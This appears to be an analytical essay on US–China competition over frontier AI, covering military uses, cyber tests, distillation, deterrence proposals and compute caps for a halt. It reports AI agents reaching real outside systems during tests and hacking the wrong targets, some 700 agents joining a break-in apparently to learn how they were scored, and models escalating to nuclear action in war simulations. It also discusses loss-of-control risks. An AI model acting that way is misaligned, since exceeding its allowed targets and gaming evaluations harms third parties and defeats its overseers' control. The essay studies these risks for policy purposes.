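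Advising commanders depends more on a model's judgment, which may not be better in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz discuss experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with 12 newer models and found that stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. Models have improved a great deal since then, and simulated crises differ from real ones, so the next model might still be a much better adviser, but a commander would not automatically benefit from using it.

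The military case for leading at the frontier rests largely on weapons that do not exist yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI systems that could locate nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers, and it presents superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. Qi worries that if AI lets the stronger power find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, the weaker power may feel that it has to use them or lose them. Powell's argument that ordinary gains matter little between nuclear powers would not apply in this case, and military advantage would depend very heavily on having the most capable models. So far, nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system.

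### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 showed how much military users depend on civilian models. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and began moving its work to other suppliers. Vincent reports that Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said on September 10 that the military had moved about 90% of the classified work.

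Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on any single model, because troops would have been worse off if that model had fallen behind the frontier. He reported that people using Maven much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had an interest in presenting the switch as a success. Still, a senior buyer's view that an outdated model is a military handicap is some evidence that analysis and command support depend on frontier models.

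The switch also suggests that no single laboratory's lead matters very much. Anthropic's models were deeply embedded in military systems, but the Pentagon replaced most of the models within months. It is harder to say how the armed forces would manage with models a year or two old, because the replacements were also frontier models.

Depending on a civilian supplier also gives that supplier some power over military work. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

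Whichever view prevails, the Pentagon can't easily advance or stop at the frontier separately from civilian users, because it runs tuned versions of the models that millions of them use for email and homework. A halt would keep both military and civilian users from getting better models.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case because a model that can break into a rival's networks gives its owner an advantage but could also do great damage if it escaped control or someone stole it.

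On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance.

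| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Both Astra models did original security research during the tests, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

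The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, provided no human or AI team to respond to the intrusion, and turned off some standard protections that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

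The gap between generations matters most for the spillover share. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, August 2026) still counted GPT-5.6 among the frontier models. In AISI's test, a model from that generation failed every time, while its successors succeeded every time. The security company Irregular measured a smaller jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so the next generation could still improve.

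Most cyberattacks don't require the most capable models. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, so governments also benefit from cheap models.

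Cheaper models are improving quickly too. Johnson describes tests by XBOW, which sells AI-driven security testing, in which mid-priced and open models now complete many moderately complex hacking tasks. Six months earlier, they tended to lose track of such tasks. Because these models cost less, a user can run them many more times, and the extra runs sometimes let them outperform the frontier model. The RUSI think tank in London expects AI that finds software vulnerabilities to spread, and notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress on its own system.

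A country can break into poorly defended networks with older models, but it has a strong reason to want the newest model for well-defended ones, at least until others catch up. Defenders have a reason to want it too. In an assessment of cyber threats through 2027, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade.

Governments can't easily leave hacking ability out of a better model. On AISI's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. According to gentic.news, AISI concluded that hacking skills emerge as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. A company that trains a model to write better code for banks will probably also make it better at hacking.

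The danger in this became visible in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the instructions described a simulation but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

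METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the companies were testing the models' ability to hack, and the models hacked the wrong targets.

In cyber, the competitive stake and the shared harm tend to rise together. Take a frontier stake of 3 and the harm figures from the worked example, 4 for one advance and 6 for two, which make a stag hunt. Suppose a new model doubles both its owner's advantage and the danger, so the stake becomes 6 and the harms 8 and 12. Advancing alone is now worthwhile only if the stake exceeds 8, and joining a race only if it exceeds 4, so the game is still a stag hunt, with twice as much to lose if trust fails. But if governments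 notice the advantage before the danger, they will compare a stake of 6 with the old thresholds of 4 and 2. Because 6 exceeds both, they will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Leading at the frontier or spreading AI through the economy

The economic question is part of an older debate about how new technologies make countries powerful. One view is that the country that invents and dominates a new industry captures the profits. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that with general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computing, the country that adopts them most widely gains more than the one that dominates the new industry.

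In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing across more of its economy and became the leading industrial power. Ding gives much of the credit to a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later led in several electronics industries without overtaking the United States, which was better at spreading computers through other industries.

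If AI follows this pattern, most of the economic gain will come from hospitals, factories and offices learning to use models that already exist, and the spillover share will be low. China's policy fits the theory well. The "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council set out in August 2025, aims for AI agents and intelligent devices to pass 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In January 2026 the government added a program for AI in manufacturing. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls this a "general-purpose infrastructure path" and contrasts it with a "model-centric" American one. Lu thinks the American path is better at quick breakthroughs but risks relying too heavily on one technical route, while China's is more stable but hard to coordinate.

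Ding's theory doesn't necessarily predict that China will win. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), he found that China ranked much lower in its ability to spread technology than in its ability to innovate. Official targets for AI adoption may not help much, since a factory can install an AI agent without becoming more productive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the economic case for having the best models. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn money directly into labor, and its power will then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A better model could also finish whole jobs that its predecessor could only start, as in AISI's test, where the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Ding's historical cases include nothing quite like this, because people still had to redesign factories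 around electric motors. Yet even *Superintelligence Strategy* says that successful adoption will be a determining factor in national strength.

Research may depend on the frontier more than ordinary business does. Lu describes the Genesis Mission, an American program begun in November 2025 that uses frontier models for national research in energy, materials, climate and the life sciences. A country whose models make discoveries first could patent them, build on them or keep them secret. In AISI's test, both Astra models did original research that GPT-5.6 Sol could not turn into a successful attack, a small example of the model generation making a difference. But this example comes from one field in which success is easy to check, and many laboratories also have to wait for physical experiments.

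The leading American companies have attracted many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports more than a billion monthly users for Google's app. In China, the official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier. These figures are hard to compare, but they aren't evidence that one company or country has captured the whole market.

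American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026. In February 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI laboratories are worth at most $800 million, about a tenth of 1% of the American total. Commercial demand therefore has much more influence over the frontier than military purchasing. But the spending doesn't show that investors value having the most capable models over spreading their use, because the same data centers train new models and run existing ones for customers.

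So far the lead that this money buys has been short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Benchmark gaps are an imperfect guide to usefulness, and seven months may matter more now that models improve so fast. A few months separated a model that always failed AISI's cyber test from one that always passed. But a seven-month lead hardly matters to a hospital that takes two years to change how it keeps records.

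### Distillation and open weights

Followers stay close partly through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This lets them avoid some of the leader's expensive trial and error. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a laboratory can protect itself to some extent by keeping its best models private.

Open weights also spread the gains. When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall the weights. Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. If a free model from Z.ai is good enough for a customer, an American company can't charge that customer much for a better one.

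Distillation and open weights reduce the reward for leading by shortening the lead. Suppose a lead is worth 1 for each month it lasts. A seven-month lead is then worth 7, which puts the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma in the worked example. If distillation and open weights cut the lead to three months, it is worth 3, and the rivals are in a stag hunt instead. Tan's finding that racing pressure falls when the winner has to share the prize also applies here, except that the leader shares it unwillingly.

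Copied and open models can also increase the shared danger by giving hazardous abilities to people whom neither government controls. The NCSC's evidence on cheap models suggests this has begun in cyber. Leading developers may respond to copying by rushing to the next model, or by keeping their strongest models for themselves and their governments. Secret models are harder to distill, so the military stakes could stay high even while the commercial stakes fall.

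The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

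Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the US official is right, cutting off access to US models would lengthen the US lead and make competition over frontier models more consequential, whereas the other two sources' account implies that Chinese developers would stay fairly close anyway. Neither side has published enough evidence to show which account is correct.

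### Adding up the uses

The ratings in the table below give a rough estimate of the military spillover share, assuming that low dependence means a share of 0.1, medium 0.3 and high 0.7. These values are guesses, but the calculation shows which uses matter. Drones, targeting and logistics rate low, while intelligence analysis and command support rate medium. If all five are equally important, their average share is 0.18. With total stakes of 10, that is just below the 0.2 at which the frontier game stops being easy, so each state would hold regardless of what its rival did.

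Cyber operations against well-defended networks score 0.7. Including them at the same weight as each of the others raises the average to 0.27, which makes the game a stag hunt. If cyber accounts for more than about 42% of the military stakes, the average passes 0.4 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the states are in therefore depends on how much cyber operations will matter in war compared with drones and artillery.

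Economic uses could raise or lower the share of overall advantage that depends on the most capable models. Ordinary business use is probably the largest component and would lower that share, while research would raise it. A breakthrough that threatened nuclear forces, if one is possible, would outweigh everything else.

| Use | Dependence on the next frontier model | Main evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
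|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Low | Small onboard models greatly improved Ukrainian strikes | Wartime figures; coordinating large swarms may need more |
| Targeting | Low | Computer vision came first, and much of the gain comes from combining data | Maven users reportedly prefer newer language models |
| Logistics | Low | Poor access to existing models slows staff down | One official's experience of general office work |
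| Intelligence analysis | Medium | The Pentagon buys several frontier models and fears falling behind | Officials have an interest in defending the purchases |
| Command support | Medium | Commanders want faster analysis, but newer models still escalated in simulations | Older models and artificial scenarios |
| Cyber, poorly defended targets | Low | Attackers succeed with cheap open models | Defenses may improve |
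| Cyber, well-defended targets | High | The previous generation failed every run of a test that both newer models always passed | No active defenders, and a setup error helped the models |
| Weapons that threaten nuclear forces | High | Theoretical arguments from American and Chinese writers | No public demonstration |
| AI use across the economy | Low | Historical cases in which wide adoption mattered more than leadership | Few cases, and AI may replace workers more directly |
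| Selling AI models and services | Medium | Leading companies have over a billion users, but followers are months behind | User counts say little about profit |
| Scientific research | Medium to high | New models do original work that older ones cannot | Best evidence comes from fields where results are easy to check |

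## How near-term competition feeds frontier development, and who gains from a halt

A product that runs well on last year's model can still help pay for next year's. The spillover share leaves this out because it measures only what a state would gain from the next advance at the frontier. Two governments could stop advancing the frontier, compete only in uses that both permit, and still get steadily closer to being able to build the systems they had ruled out.

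### From today's products to tomorrow's models

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Customers pay for much of this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen to $17 billion, though its losses have also grown (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic hurrying to meet unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its agents for programming and office work.

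Expected sales matter as well as past ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports annual revenue of $81 billion at the company's current pace and $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of those commitments and leases by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, so it needs its business to keep growing.

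Military contracts contribute far less funding. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract would cover about two days of its recent computing bill, so an agreement that stopped armed forces from buying AI would hardly slow frontier development.

The chips that serve customers can also train new models, although a company that moves chips to training has fewer left for paying users, and large training runs need fast connections between chips. Anthropic's $10 billion total doesn't show how much of the computing went into training. Still, a country that builds data centers for banks and hospitals acquires most of what it would need for a restricted training run.

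Finally, deployed models help to build their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do from fully autonomous research, in which AI systems develop new AI without people. It says that most frontier companies are planning for fully autonomous research, and it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Company leaders have an incentive to sound optimistic about their prospects, and a plan for full autonomy is not evidence that it is close.

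Partial automation matters too, because researchers who can hand over some of their programming can try more ideas.

These links could weaken a halt even if both sides comply. Suppose two states stop when a restricted model would take either of them 12 months to train, but both keep selling permitted AI. If their data center capacity doubles every year, the same training run would take three months after two years. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed each year, it would take about three weeks. Each state would then have far less time to notice if the other cheated.

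Permitted uses of AI differ in how much they contribute to frontier development. A drone's onboard chip is useless for training large models, and a factory that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing to the developer. Ordinary business use probably contributes most, although it depends little on having the newest model. Permitted uses can therefore strongly advance frontier development over several years, even if only a small share of the activity spills over into it today.

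### Deterrence at the top, competition below

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the fullest proposal for running both contests at once. Its authors are AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. Mazarr summarizes its three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The great powers would deter each other from the most dangerous projects, keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and otherwise compete, especially in drones, chip supply and the use of AI.

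Under the deterrent part, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might bring dominance or escape control. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes possible responses that escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and then wider hostilities. The main red line Hendrycks has proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research autonomously.

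In the worked example, sabotage would lower the payoff from advancing alone. In the fully tied game with g = 5, a state gains 1 by advancing while its rival stops. Suppose successful sabotage removes both the advantage and the danger, and leaves the state with a loss of 1 from wasted investment. Advancing then has a negative expected payoff if sabotage succeeds more than half the time. But if g is 14, a lone advance is worth 10, and sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time to deter it. A threat of sabotage that would deter a state seeking a modest lead might therefore not deter one that expects to dominate the world.

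MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable, because developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and after early attacks it knows that worse ones may follow.

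Several of the competitive measures would weaken the deterrent, most clearly the one on chips. Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile supply chain for AI hardware among the reasons a rival could disrupt a project, since a powerful state could block supplies for months or years. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries guarantee their access to chips, which would make them harder to deter as well as more competitive.

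Security raises the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that the nonproliferation part includes protecting model weights. Deterrence, however, requires that each power remain able to disrupt the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. In principle, a laboratory could keep out criminals but remain open to attack by a major state, and laboratories may be roughly in that position now. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts them at level two or three on a five-level scale whose top level means resisting a state's highest-priority operations. But the same weakness lets the rival steal the models, and a government that wants to stay ahead is unlikely to tolerate that for long.

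Coding agents make it harder to detect when a company is nearing the red line. MIRI points out that a model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research, so ordinary commercial progress carries a company toward that line. A state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague red lines can still deter, since nobody has taken down the US power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring retaliation. But everyone would notice a blackout immediately, while the share of research that AI does inside a company can rise for years with no obvious moment to respond.

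Drones and the wider use of existing models cause these problems to a lesser degree, so the approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* works best where near-term competition and frontier development were already nearly separate. It works less well for chips, data centers and coding agents, which matter most to frontier development.

Mazarr would avoid the conflict by dropping the threats. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In his alternative, the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and protect their own, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. These plans fit much better with economic competition, because secure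 chips and data centers would add to stability. But they don't stop either state from advancing. They suit a world in which progress is gradual and accidents are survivable, which is what Mazarr expects.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* tries to show that even people who expect superintelligence to be decisive should not want to race for it. Katzke and Futerman accept two premises from the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

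From these premises they derive three dangers that a state would have to overcome in turn:

- War. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.
- Loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. The sudden leap that makes it decisive also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
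- Concentration of power. Whoever controlled the system could overpower the institutions of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

A racing state could avoid the danger of war in only three ways, and each has a problem. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival project to beat. The state might keep its project secret, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centers. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't help much either, because it stops the rival from keeping pace by stealing research and so gives it more reason to attack.

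Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one-ninth, or about 11%, compared with 50% in the stag hunt with g = 3. This low threshold lets them argue that imperfect verification would be enough, but only because they assume that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race.

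The political scientist James Fearon rejects the first premise, arguing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, choose its moves at random, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities. Fearon points to North Korea, which far richer and stronger countries dare not invade.

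If Fearon is right, the main reason to race disappears, and so does much of the reason for a preventive attack. But the danger of losing control of AI remains, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. States might also act on a false belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not currently see a decisive disadvantage approaching.

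Another reply is that a state may pursue frontier AI for something less than world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* addresses people who expect a decisive advantage, and it concedes that gradual progress would probably not produce one. In the tied game, though, a moderate g was enough to start a race. A government that wants better cyber weapons and a richer economy could keep advancing without deciding to race for superintelligence, and its rival would see no single project worth going to war over.

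The most serious reply, I think, is one about belief: a state may doubt the danger but not the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that losing control of a decisive weapon would be terrible, but they take no position on how likely it is. They claim that rapid progress makes it more likely, but a government that trusts its engineers could accept this and still think the risk is low. In the earlier example, loss of control is three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States waits. At a 10% risk of losing control, waiting was better, with an expected harm of 0.24 against 0.30 for building. At a 2% risk, building has an expected harm of 0.02 × 3, or 0.06, and waiting has one of 0.2 × (0.02 × 3 + 0.98), or about 0.21, so the government would build. Building is better whenever the risk is below about 8%, a threshold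 well within the range over which informed people disagree.

Bessent's remark that China getting ahead is America's "biggest risk" on AI suggests that some officials think as this reply describes. The danger of war remains, because it depends on the rival's fears, however confident the builder is. Some leaders also wouldn't see concentrated power as a drawback, especially if they expected to hold it.

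Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion to Katzke and Futerman from weaker premises. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader may need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and theft or sabotage could stop it from getting there. With these changes, they say, racing is no longer dominant.

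That is true only in the strict sense. With these payoffs, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. The payoff for racing alone has to fall below 3 before trust can help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they suggest that the risks may be worse than their tables allow, which would bring that payoff below 3. They add that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race too, an effect that no fixed table captures.

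### Who pays for a halt

Even governments that agree about the danger may disagree about a halt, because they would lose different amounts from it. Suppose the leader would lose 2, in advances it would have made first, and the follower would lose 1. With k = 1, Grieco's formula adds the difference between these losses to the leader's loss and subtracts it from the follower's, giving 3 for the leader and 0 for the follower.

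If each state expects to lose 2.5 in a race, the leader therefore refuses the halt, while the follower is happy to sign.

As in the earlier example of an unequal deal, compensation from the follower, here of 0.5, would even out the two sides' losses. In practice, the follower might provide it by accepting continued limits on its chip purchases or by stopping at a lower level of capability than the leader. Many real proposals instead have the leader compensate the follower. "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would combine domestic regulation of frontier AI with broad sharing of its benefits, and members would jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed outside. Sharing benefits makes sense if the countries behind need persuading, but it makes the losses more unequal if the leader is the reluctant party.

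Companies would bear some of the cost too. A halt could leave Anthropic with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills and a product that improves more slowly than its investors expected. It could still sell permitted services, and might sell more of them if customers stopped waiting for the next model. But firms with commitments this large have a strong reason to lobby against a halt, and the United States has more such firms than China.

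A halt can also hurt the follower more than the leader. Suppose a halt fixes each country at its current level, and that without it the follower would have caught up. The leader still gives up advances worth 2, but it keeps a lead worth, say, 3, so it comes out 1 ahead. The follower loses the 1 from before plus the 3 it would have gained by catching up. That total of 4 is more than the 2.5 it would lose in a race, so the follower refuses the halt even if it cares nothing about the gap.

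The Soviet Union faced a choice of this kind in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to a study that Hatz reviews, Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to lock in American nuclear dominance. By the same account, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did better because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. That treaty also preserved a nuclear hierarchy, but one that favored both superpowers.

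American critics of a halt usually fear the opposite. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and therefore gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. This argument assumes China would keep advancing during the halt. It could do so by cheating, or legally if the agreement capped everyone at the level the leader had already reached.

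Which country gains therefore depends on the halt's terms and on how the gap would have changed without it. If AI begins to automate its own development, a small lead could grow quickly, and the leader would give up a lot by stopping. If distillation and theft continue to make catching up cheaper than leading, the lead would shrink anyway, and the leader might benefit from freezing it. But the American government may expect to pull away while the Chinese government expects to catch up. Both would then see the same halt as a loss, and possibly no payment that either would offer could satisfy both.

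## Where a line between permitted and restricted AI could be drawn

Two governments have to agree on which AI a halt covers before they can argue about who gains from it. They could draw the line by how people use a system, how much computation goes into training it, or what it can do. They could also choose not to restrict each other's development and decide only which kinds of safety research to share.

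A line between permitted and restricted AI separates military and economic competition from the shared risks if most of the military and economic stakes are in permitted AI, most of the danger is in restricted AI, and little of either crosses the line.

### Rules on use

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, restricts how armies use AI but not the models themselves. It is fairly easy to accept because each side gives up little, but it does almost nothing about a model that escapes control in a laboratory or helps someone make a pathogen.

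The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for itself, Directive 3000.09, which calls for senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* describes it as an internal directive that applies to suppliers through their contracts. The directive gives rivals only limited assurance, because the Pentagon can rewrite it.

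Rules on use work best when the forbidden thing has a single purpose. An international protocol bans laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the protocol as a precedent for its draft treaty on AI, and notes that the protocol's wording does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or building one by accident. A frontier model has no single purpose. Hatz found that this is why scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, although they accept that it could include one.

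Some regimes cover only civilian AI. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and similarly limited its work to the non-military domain.

Suppose a company sells the same model to a hospital and a defense ministry. The Act covers the hospital's system but excludes the ministry's if the ministry uses it only for defense. This holds even if the model's weights are unchanged, because the exclusion applies to systems "with or without modification". The two buyers answer to different authorities, but any dangerous tendency the model learned in training is present in both copies. The overlap can also help, since a flaw the company fixes for its civilian customers is fixed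 in the ministry's copy too.

A larger gap would open if a government trained a frontier model purely for military use, because the Act would not cover that model at all, however dangerous it was. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defense policy. The line therefore depends on legal authority and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The legal boundary is also blurred. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it does not exclude.

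These rules may prevent particular harms, such as a machine starting a war because of a false warning, but none of them affects whether a state advances at the frontier or holds where it is. Two states that obeyed all of them could still race to train the most capable model.

### Limits on training computation

A compute threshold applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A government that knows how many chips a company has can therefore apply the rule before training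 starts.

The best-known threshold now in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The United States once required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations, but it has revoked that order (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). A halt would use the same measurement but forbid any training run above the line, which neither rule did.

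Such a cap roughly matches the worked example's distinction between pushing and advancing. Armies could still buy drones and connect existing models to their data, and companies could keep installing those models in factories and offices. But both countries would give up the next generation of cyber tools and research assistants, where the newest models matter most.

A fixed cap on training computation permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that let them reach the same capability with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

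Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, estimates a fall of around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how many times more computation a model trained later at the cap would have needed when the cap began.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
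|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50-fold (high end) | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |

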